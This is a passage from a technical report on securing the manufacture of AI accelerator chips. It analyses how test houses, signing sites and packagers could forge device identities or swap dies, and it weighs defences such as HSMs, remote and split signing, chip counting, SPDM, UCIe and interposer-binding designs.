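Other chips use the PUF only to derive a private key internally. Nobody outside these chips needs the PUF's output, and a factory that recorded it would in effect have a copy of the private key.

A list of public keys is the least useful to a thief, who can't sign anything with it. The thief might learn how many chips the vendor has made, and could search the keys for signs of a weak random number generator. But a K1 shows its certificate to every verifier, so stealing the list mainly saves the thief from collecting the keys one at a time.

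Editing the list is more dangerous if verifiers accept any chip on it, as with the attestation service that Flashbots describes. The vendor has to protect such a list from tampering even if it is willing to publish every entry.

Nvidia hasn't published what its factories record about each GPU. A buyer could ask whether a copy of the device key has ever existed outside the chip and, if so, who deleted it.

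### What an altered test program could change

A corrupted test program can do damage without ever seeing the device key, for example by writing the wrong fuses. According to OpenTitan's *manuf testplan*, a separate step at final test configures most of the chip's countermeasures and hardware options before the chip gets its identity. If a program left one of these countermeasures off, the chip would still work and get a certificate, just as it would if a test port were left open.

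In OpenTitan's newer process, the program that the tester loads through the debug port also sets the fuses holding the secure boot root keys, which determine whose software the chip will accept. An altered program could presumably write an attacker's key there. The chip might then run the attacker's provisioning software, which could misuse the device key or report a false one. The older specification avoids this by having the chip check the provisioning software against public keys in ROM, which the tester can't change.

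OpenTitan's unmodified provisioning software would help expose wrong fuse settings, because it hashes four groups of settings and puts the hashes into the certificate data. Whoever signs the certificate can compare these hashes with the expected values. But an attacker's software could report the expected values whatever the fuses contain. The unmodified software also has a small gap, because it hashes some settings before the tester writes them, using their intended values. A correct hash therefore doesn't prove that the tester wrote those settings correctly.

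A test program could also leave fuses unlocked. In Caliptra, the tester locks a group of fuses by writing a checksum for it, after which nobody can change those fuses except to erase them when the chip is retired, according to the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide. If the program skipped the checksum for the chip's seed, somebody could later blow the remaining fuses. They couldn't restore a blown fuse, but they could turn the whole seed into ones. This would change the device key, so the chip would no longer match its certificate. An attacker would gain little beyond disabling the chip, unless they did this before the chip requested the certificate.

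If secret keys ever passed through the tester, someone could easily hide them in its logs. A test house that provisions 2,000 chips a day could record all their 256-bit keys in 64 kilobytes, far less than ordinary test data takes up. The vendor can also use logs to check which version of the provisioning software ran. OpenTitan's software, for example, prints a hash of itself for this purpose. This catches accidental use of the wrong version, but someone who controls the tester can write any hash into the log.

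Finally, the tester could try to replace the chip's public key with a false one, since it carries the certificate request from the chip to the appliance. In OpenTitan's newer process, the chip signs its certificate data with a key derived from a secret it received at wafer sort, which should prevent the replacement if the tester hasn't kept that secret. If a false key did get through, the genuine chip wouldn't match its own certificate. The older specification has a final test for this mismatch, but the chip reports the result to the tester, which could falsify it, so the vendor would need to repeat the test somewhere else.

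Unlike a copied key, wrong fuses leave evidence that anyone with suitable access can find. Suppose a corrupted program alters 1 per cent of the K1s. If the vendor checks 100 finished chips at random, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 chips, the chance is 95 per cent. A careful attacker would alter only the few chips they needed, and random checks would probably miss those.

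### Research on untrusted test sites

OpenTitan's designers assume that the foundry and the test house won't collude. *The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities* (2021) examines a dishonest test site that has help from a foundry. It concludes that existing defences that authenticate the chip or disguise its design are inadequate when a root of trust receives its secrets at such a site.

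Researchers have proposed several replacements. In *POCA* (2021), the vendor authenticates each chip when it first powers on, during wafer sort, and agrees on a secret key with it to encrypt everything the vendor sends afterwards. The designers implemented the protocol and found that it resisted every attack they knew of, but they also chose the attacks, which weakens the guarantee. *PROTECTS* (2023) also treats the foundry and the test house as untrustworthy. On a sample processor, it increased the chip's area by 0.36 per cent and its power use by 0.54 per cent.

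The most detailed of these designs is CITADEL, described in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). It covers an attack in which a test site copies a new chip's ID while the chip is registering with the vendor, then uses the ID to register a counterfeit. This wouldn't work against the K1, whose serial number is public and useless without x, but it is a danger if the vendor recognises chips by ID alone.

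In CITADEL, physically unclonable function (PUF) cells spread across the chip each produce a response. A small security processor on the chip combines these responses and hashes the result into a 256-bit ID. It encrypts the ID with a key from a hardware security module (HSM) and sends it to the vendor's online registry, which refuses any ID already registered.

The rule against duplicates favors the chip that registers first. If a test site copied an ID, it could register the counterfeit before the genuine chip. The registry would then reject the genuine chip, and the test site could report that chip as defective. The protection therefore depends on keeping the ID secret during registration, and Raj and colleagues rely on the HSM to do this. They assume that a criminal could destroy the HSM, like a cash machine, but couldn't make it work incorrectly. They also keep the chip physically inside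 the HSM throughout the process. That would be awkward on a production line, where chips are on wafers or in the sockets of ordinary testers.

Raj and colleagues estimated how much more area and power a chip needs with CITADEL, but did not test how well it resists attack. They added it to three sample processors and used design software to calculate the results for old 250- and 45-nanometre manufacturing processes. On average, it increased area by 10.5 to 17.5 per cent and power use by 10.9 to 17.9 per cent. These percentages are large mainly because the sample processors are small. At 45 nanometres, CITADEL occupies about 0.76 square millimetres, less than 0.1 per cent of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator, although protecting more of the accelerator's circuits would add to this. A vendor of AI chips is unlikely to reject such a design because of the extra area or power.

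### Insiders and the HSM

The damage a dishonest employee can do depends on which system they control. The operator of one tester can record the data that passes through it or run a corrupted program on it. An engineer who maintains the test programs could affect every tester at the site. An administrator of the provisioning appliance may be able to request false certificates, and someone with access to the vendor's database can steal or edit every site's records at once.

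An HSM on the test floor keeps all of these people from copying the signing key. With injection, the HSM can also encrypt each chip's secrets before they reach the tester. If the chip attaches a tag to its certificate request, the HSM can check the tag before signing, as it does for every request in Caliptra's sequence. The CHIPS Alliance also recommends putting the HSM on an isolated manufacturing network, and its fuse map reserves 16 bytes in each chip for an HSM identifier. If the tester writes the correct identifier, investigators could later identify which chips a suspect HSM had handled.

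The computer that sends requests to the HSM is a weaker point. When OpenTitan's signing server starts, it reads two of the HSM's PINs from its settings, one for ordinary use and one for the security officer. An administrator who could read those settings might be able to get signatures from the HSM without seeing the signing key. The comparison with a cash machine therefore fits the HSM better than it fits the server, which already has the PINs.

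OpenTitan's specification requires the appliance to prove its identity to the vendor's cloud service before receiving the secrets that enable signing. A vendor that became suspicious could withhold them. However, the specification also requires the appliance to store messages when the network connection is unreliable, so the vendor may not learn about a false certificate until later.

A limit on signatures would reduce the damage in the meantime. Microsemi, a maker of programmable chips, sells a production system based on HSMs that protects against a factory programming more devices than its customer ordered. If an HSM can sign 100 certificates a second, a dishonest administrator could use it to certify 3.6 million imaginary K1s in one ten-hour night. If the production line makes 2,000 chips a day and the HSM stops after 2,100 signatures that day, only about 100 are left for forgeries. The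 HSM has to do the counting itself, since the administrator could reset a counter on the server. The administrator could still get more signatures by having accomplices report working chips as failures, but the vendor might notice the drop in yield.

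## Can a factory make chips without being able to certify them?

A vendor can prevent its factories from issuing certificates by keeping the signing key at a site they don't control. The chip makes its own device key, the factory collects the certificate requests, and the vendor signs them at that site. A dishonest factory employee then has no signing key to steal, but the vendor still needs a way to distinguish a real K1's request from one that the employee made on a laptop.

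### Intel's process for outside test houses

Chowdhury, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), who work at Intel, describe a process of this kind in a paper for Digital Content Protection, the company that licenses HDCP copy protection for video. It has four steps:

1. At wafer sort, each die gets a key pair. The test house reads out the public key and lists it in a file called a manifest, along with the die's identifier. It signs the manifest with a key that the next site already trusts, and sends it over a secure connection.
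2. A separate certificate facility turns each public key into a certificate request and passes it to a certificate authority, which signs it. The authority can belong to the customer. Otherwise, its root key can be in HSMs at a secure site with no network connection.
3. The certificates go back to the test house, which writes them into fuses or flash memory, usually at final test.
4. The test house physically disables access to the certificate storage.

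The certificate facility and the final test site handle no secrets, so a thief at either site finds only public keys and certificates.

The weak point is the key that signs the manifest. Anyone who can use it can add a public key to the manifest and get a certificate for it, even though the manifest key can't sign certificates itself. Chowdhury and colleagues don't specify who controls this key, but the manifest comes from the test house, so somebody there can presumably use it. The certificate authority also has little chance of catching a false entry. A certificate request normally includes a signature made with the matching private key, but here the certificate facility writes the request and has only the public key, so it can't include that signature.

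The process also doesn't require the chip to make its own key. The chip can generate one with a PUF or an on-chip random number generator, but an Intel facility can also generate keys in advance and inject them, which Chowdhury and colleagues recommend as cheap and flexible. Moving the signing key out of the factory doesn't protect against copies of injected keys. The keys also exist from wafer sort onwards, when the scan chain is normally open, whereas OpenTitan and Caliptra wait until it is closed.

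### Who signs for a Caliptra chip

The company that signs doesn't have to be the one that sells the chip. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes three ways to deliver chips that contain Caliptra.

| Scenario | Who writes the secret and collects the request | Who signs | What the chip has on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner builds its own chips | Owner | Owner, at once or later from a secure database | Whatever the owner chooses |
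| A vendor builds for one owner | Vendor, which sends the requests to the owner | Owner, when the chips arrive | A secret but no certificate |
| A vendor builds for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | A secret and a certificate |

A cloud company that orders its own accelerator can use the arrangement in the middle row, which gives the factory the least power. The company can ask each arriving chip to sign a fresh random number, and certify the chip only if its answer matches a request on the list. If somebody in the factory added a false request, the company will never certify it, because no chip will arrive to match it. A regulator who suspects the cloud company itself can't rely on the result.

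Nvidia mostly sells to many buyers, who expect each chip to arrive with a valid certificate. The bottom row fits that business best, but it requires the vendor to sign certificates for chips it may never have handled, because the testers that collect the certificate requests may be in a contractor's building.

### What a certificate request proves

Suppose an employee of a test house picks a random secret y, computes Y = yG, and writes a certificate request for Y with an unused K1 serial number. The employee signs the request with y. The vendor checks the signature against Y, and it passes.

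This check stops people from obtaining certificates for public keys whose secrets they don't know, but it doesn't show where y is. *Appendix B* of the documentation for Secure Device Onboard, a system that connects new devices to their owners' networks, recommends generating the key and the request inside the device. It also allows a manufacturer with good enough security to create both outside, program the device with the private key, and discard its own copy. The vendor receives the same kind of request either way, and can't tell whether the manufacturer really discarded its copy.

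The CHIPS Alliance warns in its Caliptra specification that, with version 1.0 alone, someone in the supply chain could impersonate a chip by submitting their own request to the vendor's certificate authority. Version 2.0 adds a check on where requests come from.

### A lot with 450 spare serial numbers

Suppose a production lot of K1 wafers has 1,500 dies. Each die gets a serial number at wafer sort, where 1,050 pass and 450 fail. If the signing site checks only that a serial number is real and has no certificate yet, a dishonest test house can send 1,050 genuine requests, plus 450 that pair the failed dies' serial numbers with keys it made itself. A search for duplicates would not catch this because each serial number is used only once. The test house then has 450 certified identities that it can run in software anywhere.

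A cheat could also use the rejected dies. A die may fail because of a broken memory controller or too many bad cores, but its root of trust takes up a tiny part of the silicon and probably still works. Most of the 450 rejects could therefore generate a real key and send a real request. The cheat could mount one on a small board and have it answer for an accelerator that doesn't exist. Proving that a request came from K1 silicon wouldn't prevent this, so the vendor also has to check that the die became a finished K1.

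### Secrets that vouch for a die

The tag that an OpenTitan chip attaches to its request would stop all 450 software forgeries, because a test house can't compute a tag for Y without knowing the secret used to make it. Requests from rejected dies would still pass.

The difficulty is getting the secret into the chip without exposing it to the foundry or the tester. In OpenTitan's newer process, the appliance supplies a 256-bit "wafer authentication secret" and the tester passes it to the die at wafer sort, so the company that runs the tester can keep a copy. At 32 bytes each, copies of the secrets for all 1,500 dies would fit in 48 kilobytes.

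OpenTitan therefore assumes that the foundry doesn't collude with the test house to attack this step. The assumption is more plausible if the foundry does the wafer sort and another company does the final test, as in OpenTitan's example. The foundry then knows the secrets, but the requests come from the test house, which doesn't know them. If one test house does both jobs, it has everything it needs to attack the step alone. Even with two companies, one employee with the right access at each would be enough to break the assumption. To judge this protection, a buyer should first ask who does the wafer sort.

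Caliptra 2.x relies on a similar tag. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the chip signs its request with its own device key, then adds a tag computed with a "vendor secret". If all chips of a model share that secret, a single leak lets the test house forge requests for any chip of that model. Giving each die a different secret limits the damage from one leak, but doesn't help if a tester records all the secrets.

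*Secure provisioning in an untrusted environment*, a Freescale patent (Case, Covey and colleagues, 2015), already described dividing the work between companies. One company embeds secret values in the chips, and another adds the trust anchor, the data the chip uses to decide whom to trust. This also fails if the companies share what they know.

### POCA's time limit

The *POCA* protocol tries to recognise a real die by how quickly it can do a particular calculation, without storing any secret in it. Sami, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain the protocol in *SAP* as part of a larger design. They assume that the foundry can find anything hidden in the layout and that the test house's machines may record everything that passes through them.

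The vendor adds a small circuit to the chip that turns a random starting value and a number of clock cycles into a response. Before production, the vendor works out the responses to many such challenges. It puts the challenges, the responses and the time limits in an HSM on the test floor. When a die powers on for the first time, at wafer sort:

1. The HSM sends an unused challenge through the tester and starts a timer.
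2. The chip picks a temporary secret a and computes A = aG. It joins A to a hash of A, scrambles the result with its response to the challenge, and sends it back.
3. If the answer is late, the HSM rejects the chip. Otherwise it uses the stored response to unscramble the message and checks that the hash matches A.
4. The HSM picks its own secret b and sends the chip B = bG. Both can now compute the same number, since aB = bA = abG, and they use it to encrypt later messages.

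The K1 could use this shared number to tag its certificate request. A recording of the session wouldn't reveal the number, and the HSM never reuses a challenge. The challenges are 160 bits long, so nobody can make a table of all the responses. Sami and colleagues say software is slower than the circuit, so it can't imitate the chip.

But the foundry has the circuit's layout and can print it. It could make a small chip with little on it besides that circuit, which attaches a key the foundry chose and should answer in time. It could also use an extra K1 die. Sami and colleagues reply that an extra die wouldn't help an attacker, because only one chip gets the shared secret in each session and the HSM authorises only a set number of chips. Those rules limit how many devices can pass, but they don't ensure that the devices that pass are the right ones.

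The limit also depends on when the HSM checks the dies. If it authenticates all 1,500 K1s before the electrical tests, the limit has to include the 450 that fail. If it authenticates only dies that have passed, the limit can be 1,050, but the vendor has to trust whoever reports the test results.

### Comparing records from two test floors

The vendor can avoid secret tags if it gets the same information from two companies. For example, one company could do the wafer sort and report each die's public key X directly to the vendor. Another could do the final test, have each packaged chip sign a fresh random number from the vendor, and forward the signature. The vendor would issue a certificate only if the signature verifies against an X in the wafer-sort record.

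The final test house can't substitute its own Y, because that Y isn't in the record. The wafer-sort company can add a Y of its own to the record, but no packaged chip will be able to authenticate with it. A forger needs help at both sites, so this scheme also assumes that they don't collude, but it has no shared secret that could leak. The drawback is that x has to exist at wafer sort, as in Intel's process. If the scan chain is still open then, the wafer-sort company may be able to copy x, which would be worse than a forgery.

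Other records from wafer sort are weaker. In the older OpenTitan process, the appliance at final test can receive a list of the device IDs collected at wafer sort, according to OpenTitan. This stops a test house from inventing IDs, but not from attaching a false key to a real ID. The vendor could also record electrical measurements. Sami and colleagues store the frequencies of two oscillators on each chip, one of which ages faster, to catch used chips sold as new. An inspector who has the chip can repeat the measurement, but a distant signing site has to accept the numbers the tester sends, and a dishonest tester could copy them from the earlier record.

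Tom Katsioulas, who runs the consultancy Archon Design Solutions, proposes a signed record of every hand-off. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, he says each company from the foundry onwards should issue a certificate that refers to the previous one. The foundry would issue the first certificates, for whole wafers, under the vendor's authority. The scheme would make it easier to trace a false chip to the site where it first appeared, but it would give the foundry some of the power that remote signing is meant to take away. The vendor would have to mark wafer certificates clearly enough that no verifier could mistake one for a device certificate.

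### Counting chips and scrap

A quota is a simpler defence. If the signing site issues no more than 1,050 certificates for the lot, the test house can't get 450 extra. But the signing site often gets the 1,050 figure from the test house.

Suppose packaging normally ruins 2 per cent of the 1,050 good dies, or 21. The test house reports 1,055 good dies by assigning the serial numbers of five rejects to keys it made itself. The vendor signs 1,055 certificates and later receives 1,029 working chips, so the test house has to explain 26 losses instead of 21. Five extra losses are within the ordinary variation for one lot. After 100 lots, the test house has 500 false certificates, and the vendor sees a loss rate of about 2.5 per cent. If the cheating began with the first lot, the vendor may think this rate is normal.

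The vendor can fix this by revoking every certificate that has no delivered chip. In each lot it would revoke 26, including the five false ones, without affecting any chip in use. It could also wait until the chips arrive before signing anything. To keep a false certificate valid, the test house would then have to deliver a chip under that serial number, and the chip's key wouldn't match the certificate. The receiving site has to check the keys, because the serial numbers alone would look correct. It also has to count the chips honestly, and verifiers have to check for revoked certificates.

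Scrap needs similar treatment. The vendor can block the serial numbers of the 450 rejects at the signing site, have the dies sent back, and check them against each wafer's map. It should also retest a sample, since a test house could report good dies as bad in order to stockpile them. If the test house returns other broken dies in place of the good ones, the vendor should be able to detect the swap from the serial numbers in their fuses.

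Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014) would take the decision away from the test house. In their secure split test, the chip and its scan chains stay locked during testing, and the design's owner fully controls the process. But according to the University of Florida lecture on overproduction, if a design hides the chip's real function from the test floor, the tests cover less of the chip, and the chip has to go back to a trusted site for activation. For an expensive accelerator, the vendor could easily lose more money from poorer tests than from a few stolen dies.

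### Splitting the signing key

None of these checks stops a dishonest employee at the signing site. The vendor can split the signing key between two sites, much as the groups of smart-card chips from different manufacturers split theirs. In a simplified Schnorr version, the sites hold v₁ and v₂, and the vendor's public key is V = (v₁ + v₂)G. To sign a certificate, each site picks a random kᵢ, and the sites agree on R = (k₁ + k₂)G and the hash e. Each then computes sᵢ = kᵢ + evᵢ, and they add the results:

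s₁ + s₂ = (k₁ + k₂) + e(v₁ + v₂)

This is an ordinary signature for V, so customers don't need new software to check it. The calculation is harder for ECDSA and ML-DSA, the two signature schemes that Caliptra uses. A vendor that uses these schemes might prefer to issue two certificates for each chip and have verifiers require both.

Splitting the key between two sites does more good if the sites check different evidence. If both approve the test house's list, they will approve the same false requests. One site might instead check each request against the wafer-sort record, and the other, perhaps an outside auditor, against the count of delivered chips.

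### Envelope-signed requests

The Open Compute Project has drafted a different remedy for certificate requests signed only with the key they are meant to certify. The chip puts the request in a larger message, called an envelope, and signs the envelope with another key that already has a certificate. The envelope also lists the inputs used to make the new key and includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for the envelope, so they can detect a replay of an old one.

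For example, a cloud company might certify another key in each K1 it has bought, so that its own software can rely on the company's root instead of the vendor's. It asks the chip for an envelope-signed request, follows the certificates up to the vendor's root, and learns that the new key belongs to a chip the vendor has certified. In Caliptra, as the CHIPS Alliance describes it, the key that signs the envelope depends on the firmware, so the cloud company also learns which firmware the chip was running.

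A new K1 can't do this for its first certificate, because it has no certified key to sign the envelope with. If a test house already has a vendor certificate for its own Y, it can use y to sign envelopes that look as good as a real chip's. The draft is therefore useful to buyers but doesn't solve the factory's problem. It is also unfinished, and its sections on finding a device's keys and on confidential computing are only placeholders.

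A vendor could adapt the idea by certifying a temporary key in each die at wafer sort and having the chip use that key to sign an envelope at final test. OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret already serves much the same purpose. Both approaches require the vendor to trust the wafer-sort site.

### What remote signing costs

Remote signing needs very little data. A Caliptra request in the CHIPS Alliance format is 8,272 bytes, including space for both an ordinary request and one designed to resist quantum computers. The two signatures returned total 4,723 bytes. A test house that provisions 2,000 chips a day would send about 17 megabytes and receive about 9.

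Interruptions are a bigger concern. Keyfactor's *Manufacturing and Device Identity Provisioning*, from a company that sells certificate software, notes that some factories don't have a stable internet connection. If the tester waits for each signature, a six-hour outage delays 500 of those 2,000 chips, worth $15 million at an assumed $30,000 each. But the tester doesn't have to wait. In Intel's process, the chip is packaged between the request for the certificate and its loading, which gives the vendor time to sign. Caliptra makes loading the certificate into the chip optional, according to the CHIPS Alliance, and the vendor can provide it from a server instead.

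An HSM on site can sign immediately and keep working through an outage, but the vendor has to protect it in somebody else's building. Intel's IT department built a "highly secure infrastructure" for this kind of site, according to Intel's *Innovations in Confidential Manufacturing*. If a secure room, its staff and its audits cost $500,000 a year, that comes to about 68 cents per chip when spread over 730,000 chips. This might matter for a $2 sensor, but not for a $30,000 accelerator.

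The larger drawback of an on-site HSM is that if somebody misuses it, the vendor may have to revoke every certificate it ever signed. In the earlier example, this left 800 genuine chips without valid certificates for each forgery. A remote site makes misuse harder because it can compare requests from all the vendor's factories. Unlike an HSM that receives only one factory's requests, it can refuse a serial number that another test house has already used and hold a day's requests until the scrap report arrives.

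A remote site that serves every factory is also a single point of failure, since a break-in there could affect all the vendor's chips. The vendor can limit the damage by keeping a separate intermediate key for each factory at the remote site, so it can revoke one factory's certificates without affecting the others. Nvidia's facility keys for switch trays may already work this way. For a vendor of expensive accelerators, remote signing with separate keys looks like the better choice, provided the vendor also counts the chips.

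## Can dies be swapped or altered during packaging?

A packaging firm can mount a genuine die beside one the vendor never approved, and attestation may not reveal the unapproved die, because a device key identifies only the die that contains it. In a GPU like the H100, that die also does the computing, so replacing it removes the key. The risk is greater in designs that put the root of trust on a separate die.

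### What is in the package

The H100's GPU die and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) share one package, according to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023). Such packages usually place the dies side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. Engineers call this 2.5D packaging, as opposed to 3D packaging, which stacks the dies. A passive interposer contains only wires, while an active one also has transistors.

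Vendors have also begun to split the processor itself into several dies, called chiplets. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. Nvidia says the GPU has up to 288 GB of memory, in stacks of twelve dies.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) says that one vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in an existing 2.5D system and a second company makes them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets* reports that this is starting to change, particularly for memory and input/output chiplets.

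### What the identity covers

The H100's root of trust is on the GPU die, and its attestation report covers the GPU's firmware and settings. An HBM stack has a serial number that the GPU can read, but no device key, so a different stack could return the same number. The interposer has no identity. For a GPU with two compute dies, a buyer would have to ask whether each die has its own key or one key covers both.

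Nertney includes a detail about the H100's keys that Nvidia's later white paper omits. Nvidia keeps the public key, but "all copies of these private keys are destroyed during the manufacturing process". If there are copies to destroy, the private key has existed outside the GPU, so this is the best published evidence that a machine injects it into the chip. Nertney doesn't say at which manufacturing step this would happen. If it happens before packaging, the packager receives dies that already have identities.

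### A different compute die

Suppose the K1's successor, the K2, has a separate compute die and a small security die that holds x. A dishonest packager could mount a genuine security die beside a substitute compute die. If the security die hashes the firmware before sending it across, the hash will be correct regardless of which compute die receives it. The K2 will then pass attestation unless the security die also authenticates the compute die.

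Williams and colleagues say that most proposals for a root of trust in 2.5D packages use a separate chiplet like this one. They object that such a chiplet can detect only what reaches it over the package's internal network, so it can miss what a malicious neighbouring chiplet does.

A substitute die has to match the original's connections. An 800-square-millimetre die with contacts every 40 micrometres has room for 500,000 of them, and each one in use must meet the right wire at the right voltage. Designing a new die to match would take the vendor's interface documents and a foundry willing to make it, and only a government seems likely to go to that trouble. A spare die of the same design already fits, and the packager might get one from wafer-sort rejects or from a foundry that overproduced. But every extra K2 also needs a genuine security die, and the vendor can count those.

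A purpose-built substitute die could corrupt data in shared memory. Processors that share memory follow coherence rules to keep their copies of the same data consistent. Williams and colleagues describe a malicious chiplet that watches for a chosen address and requests exclusive ownership of it, which makes the other chiplets discard their copies. It collects their confirmations and then writes its own value into main memory. Each message follows the coherence rules, so the system raises no error. A substitute die might also learn secrets without sending any messages. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) studies attacks in which one chiplet observes another through physical side effects in the shared package.

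In the H100, the packager could still replace the memory, for example with cheaper stacks. Attestation alone wouldn't detect this, but a speed or capacity test might.

### A die from a scrapped package

A package can fail because one memory stack bonded badly, even though the compute die works. Suppose the K1 gets its key and certificate before packaging, and 14 of the 21 packages that fail in each lot contain a sound compute die. After 100 lots, the scrap contains 1,400 working identities. If someone moves one of these dies to a new package, its key, certificate and firmware are genuine, and no duplicate identity exists that could reveal the move. The chip would run in a data centre while a regulator's records listed it as scrap.

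Moving a die to another package is difficult. The packager has to melt the solder, break the hardened epoxy under the die, and rebuild a huge number of tiny contacts without cracking the silicon. Repair shops do move whole packaged GPUs to new circuit boards, but those contacts are far larger. A dishonest packager would find it easier to report a good die as ruined and mount it in an unrecorded package. The packager would still need memory stacks, which the vendor can also count.

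Attestation would catch the recovered die only if the vendor had revoked its certificate or never issued one. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on trust in the supply chain, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA says manufacturers can provision a device once the tester has found it good. Nitza Basoco of Teradyne points out that analysis after the test can still change a pass to a fail. A vendor that provisions dies on the tester may therefore give an identity to a die it later scraps.

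To revoke the right certificate, the vendor must know which die went into which package. The assembly firm can supply an "as-built" record, but a dishonest firm could falsify it. The record is also hard to check afterwards. Basoco gives the example of a package with ten chiplets and ten IDs, and some of those IDs may be physically unreadable because the chiplets are stacked.

Tom Katsioulas's chain of certificates includes one for each package, which a die with a root of trust can tie to its own key. A verifier that required the package certificate would reject a recovered die whose new package had none. But a test house could sign a certificate for its own unrecorded package, so the vendor would still need to count dies and memory.

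### An altered interposer

Changing the interposer wouldn't clone an H100, because the device key has no need to leave the GPU die, but it might expose customers' data on the way to memory. *CloakLM* (2026) says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which programs can read the HBM but don't encrypt its contents, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, adds memory encryption. This couldn't be tested for the paper because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM*'s account is somewhat more convincing because it is more recent and explains the engineering reason, but Nvidia would have to settle the question.

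Attestation wouldn't detect a tap on these wires. Nvidia says it aims to stop "interposers" on external buses from leaking data from the H100, but there the word means probing boards inserted between a device and its socket. Nertney puts "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform encrypts data travelling between GPUs and CPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which protects links outside the GPU package.

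The density of current packages makes a complete tap unrealistic. Rubin's 288 GB corresponds to eight stacks of 36 GB, and the HBM4 standard gives each stack 2,048 data lines, or 16,384 in total. Nvidia's figure of 22 terabytes per second works out at

22 × 10¹² × 8 / 16,384 ≈ 10.7 billion bits per second

on each line. A passive interposer can't record anything. It could only carry a copy of a signal somewhere else, and the extra metal would weaken the original. The attacker would need to hide an active circuit in the package, power it, and find a way to get the data out. A small circuit could watch a few lines, but the GPU spreads its data over thousands.

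Slow connections are a more realistic target. A chiplet design may have a few wires that carry management or test commands between dies, and a small circuit on those wires could read or alter the messages. This would matter most if the K2's security die sent keys to the compute die unencrypted. To add the circuit, the packager would need the interposer's layout and someone to manufacture an altered interposer, which is much less work than making a false compute die.

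Williams and colleagues would instead make the interposer the most trusted part of the package. Active interposers typically use older manufacturing processes, such as 65 nanometres, so a vendor could have them made at a trusted domestic plant. The network interfaces are in the interposer, so a chiplet can't fake its sender number. Circuits in the interposer also block requests for memory the chiplet has no permission to use.

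In a 64-core processor design, the coherence checks reduced performance by about 4 per cent on average. Moving the network and voltage regulators into the interposer cut the total silicon area by 18.5 per cent, and the protected design used 3.2 per cent less power than an unprotected one with a passive interposer. These figures come from general-purpose processors, which put much less load on memory than AI accelerators do. Unless the dies check the interposer, the packager could also replace the trusted one with another.

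### What SPDM and UCIe provide

The K2's security die could authenticate its neighbour much as a remote verifier authenticates the K1. SPDM, a protocol from the industry group DMTF, already lets one device request certificates and a fresh signature from another. Nvidia's attestation service checks GPU reports against SPDM. The protocol's specification, *DSP0274 1.2.3*, covers identity provisioning and authentication. With this approach, every die would need a key and a certificate, so the factories would have more identities to install and protect.

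UCIe is an open standard for connecting chiplets. UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) places SPDM and firmware authentication in the management part of a chiplet, but version 2.0 of the standard made the management features optional. Version 4.0 followed on 12 November 2026. TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* reports that it adds trusted reporting of each chiplet's state and protects management messages against alteration.

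In the reporting scheme that UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* outlines, one part of the package acts as a "Security Director", and each chiplet has a protected module called a Chiplet Trust Agent. The two derive matching symmetric keys. The agent can then compute a keyed hash of its chiplet's state, and the director compares it with the expected hash. The standard also defines lifecycle states for manufacturing, integration, field use, failure analysis and end of life, so a director could block a package from starting if it contains a die marked as failed.

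Symmetric keys take little computation to use, but they make provisioning harder to secure. The director and the agent are on different dies, which may come from different factories, and both need secrets that yield the same key. If the packaging firm installs those secrets, it can keep a copy and build a substitute die that passes authentication. The protection announced for UCIe 4.0 is for management channels, so an altered interposer could change data on the main links while a chiplet still reported its state correctly. Rubin's compute dies communicate over Nvidia's own interface, so this UCIe feature may not protect them.

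### Designs that bind dies to one another

Researchers have proposed schemes that don't rely on one security die. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) checks each chiplet's signature using multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. The final decision still depends on one chiplet. In a follow-up, *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), several chiplets first authenticate each other and then jointly check the rest. If their results for a chiplet differ, they retest it over other routes to determine whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault.

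*AuthenTree* adds as little as 0.48 per cent to a chiplet's area and takes less than a microsecond. It relies on each chiplet having a secret that is hard to copy, and it doesn't check for malicious circuits inside a chiplet that has the right secret. It also needs several trusted chiplets in the package, which an H100 doesn't have because it has only one processor die.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) bears on all three kinds of tampering, because it ties each chiplet to one particular interposer:

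1. The interposer sends signals along pairs of routes of equal length. Tiny manufacturing variations decide which signal arrives first, and each stable result supplies one bit. The interposer hashes these bits into a number R.
2. At the factory, each chiplet hashes its own ID and signature together with R. The interposer stores the result.
3. In use, the chiplet and the interposer repeat the calculation jointly, without showing each other their secrets. The result matches only if the same chiplet is on the same interposer.

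A different compute die would fail this check, and so would a genuine die in a new package. The interposer also measures how closely its paired routes match, which should reveal a hidden circuit that delays one of them.

The routing and PUF circuits occupy less than 900 square micrometres, at most 0.23 per cent of the area of the five small designs compared, and increase power use by up to 0.072 per cent. Each chiplet also needs an encryption core of about 7,000 square micrometres, which is up to 2 per cent of the area of those small designs but less than 0.001 per cent of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die. The abstract gives a delay of tens of nanoseconds, but this excludes the joint calculation. With that calculation included, authentication takes 5 to 30 microseconds, which is still negligible for a check at startup.

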